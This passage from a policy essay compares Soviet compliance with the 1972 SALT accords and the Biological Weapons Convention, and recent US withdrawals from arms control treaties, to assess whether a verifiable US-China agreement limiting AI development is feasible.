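Conflicting aims are the obstacle most attributable to China. But the Soviet Union's aims also conflicted with American ones, and it was at least as secretive as China. It signed two sets of agreements within seven weeks in 1972, and its record on one was very different from its record on the other.

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their own programme. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

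In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

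The other agreements were the SALT accords of May 1972, which American satellites could check. The Soviet Union also broke the treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American intelligence spotted the radar in 1983, during its construction. Washington complained for years, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Soviet forces largely kept to the limits on missile launchers, and later let American inspectors watch them destroy missiles under the INF Treaty.

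The Soviet case shows that a hostile, secretive state can obey important limits when its rival can check them, though checking may not have been the only reason it did so. SALT let Moscow keep a huge arsenal and confirmed its equality with Washington, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention required it to give up a whole class of weapon. Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the United States was secretly keeping biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

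Moscow also kept American inspectors out of its missile bases until after it signed the INF Treaty in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already reforming the country. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors or monitoring devices inside data centres from the start, and the Soviet record gives little reason to think that Beijing would allow that while the rivalry is intense.

How an AI agreement turned out would depend partly on what it limited. A limit on large data centres would be more like SALT, while a ban on certain kinds of research or military software would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

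Dodge and Hochberg's fear of one-sided compliance is therefore reasonable for an agreement that nobody can check, whichever hostile government signs it. The Soviet biological programme did less strategic damage than it might have because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If AI turns out to be decisive by itself, similar cheating on an AI agreement would be much more dangerous.

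### American reluctance

The United States would be a difficult partner even without a rising China. On 19 November 2026, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on the technology when he met Xi, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

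The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies when Xi promoted his proposed World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 APEC summit, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

The Trump administration is willing to talk to China about AI and to make agreements with its partners, and it mainly objects to rules that would limit American AI. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the planned AI dialogue with China should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days later the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology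 and supply chains, which Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes.

A later president who wanted such rules would have to get them through the Senate. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48 votes, with 51 against. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but only after President Obama had promised to spend heavily on modernising nuclear weapons.

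Presidents can make arms control agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The SALT freeze on launchers needed only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, though Congress also demanded that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. American politicians were as unwilling as Japanese ones to accept an inferior ratio. A president can also make a political commitment without any vote, as Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but the next president can easily abandon it.

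Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran had accepted limits on uranium enrichment and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Trump objected that important limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year after the American withdrawal.

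The United States had earlier left the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, and he considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have made deeper cuts in both arsenals.

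The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 mainly because of a Russian missile, but China was also a reason. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia later deployed the missile while denying that it broke the treaty, and in December 2018 NATO's members formally agreed that Russia was in violation. China had never joined the treaty, and American commanders said that more than 90% of its land-based missiles would have violated it. The United States could not match them with similar missiles while it remained a member.

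China's rise therefore helps explain one of these three withdrawals. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) lists three pressures on arms control over the previous decade: more intense competition between great powers, growing concern about non-compliance, and new military capabilities. All three were present in the INF case, but the United States decided to leave the ABM Treaty well before that decade.

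The timing of other agreements also suggests that China doesn't account for all of the difficulty. In a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Verified arms control therefore stalled while the United States had no rival close to its own strength. The count is a crude measure because it treats minor and major agreements alike, and governments may have needed fewer new treaties after making so many in the 1990s. Still, the American government contributed to the stall in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of negotiations. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters and might expose American defence and commercial secrets.

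American behaviour has often been more reliable than these cases suggest. The United States gave the required notice before leaving the ABM and INF treaties, and in 2023 it finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, as it had promised in the 1990s. A Chinese negotiator has more reason to fear that the United States will lawfully withdraw after the next election than that it will secretly cheat.

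### Fear of losing to China

The best reply is that fear of losing to China is the main argument against limits on AI, so China still causes much of the American reluctance. Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes*, in an interview aired shortly before the Shenzhen summit, that he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks China limits how far American companies can do so.

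This fear does not depend entirely on facts about China. Trump said in the interview that China has no guardrails, although Beijing regulates its AI companies strictly. In the late 1950s, many Americans made a bigger mistake about the Soviet Union, believing it was far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, but satellite photographs soon showed the United States was ahead. The fear helped drive a large American build-up but did not prevent SALT a decade later.

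Competition with China isn't the only argument Americans make against limiting AI. Financial Express reports that in September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Someone who believes that has no reason to accept burdensome limits, even without a rival. At APEC he objected that regulation would stifle the technology, though as a guest in Shenzhen he had an obvious reason not to talk about beating China. The fear of China probably matters most to politicians who take the danger seriously and would support limits if they thought the United States could adopt them without falling behind.

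If China were far behind, the United States could slow its own companies by ordinary law, without anyone else's consent. With China only months behind, a long slowdown requires an agreement with Beijing. China's rise is therefore the main reason the United States would need arms control, even though it also makes arms control harder.
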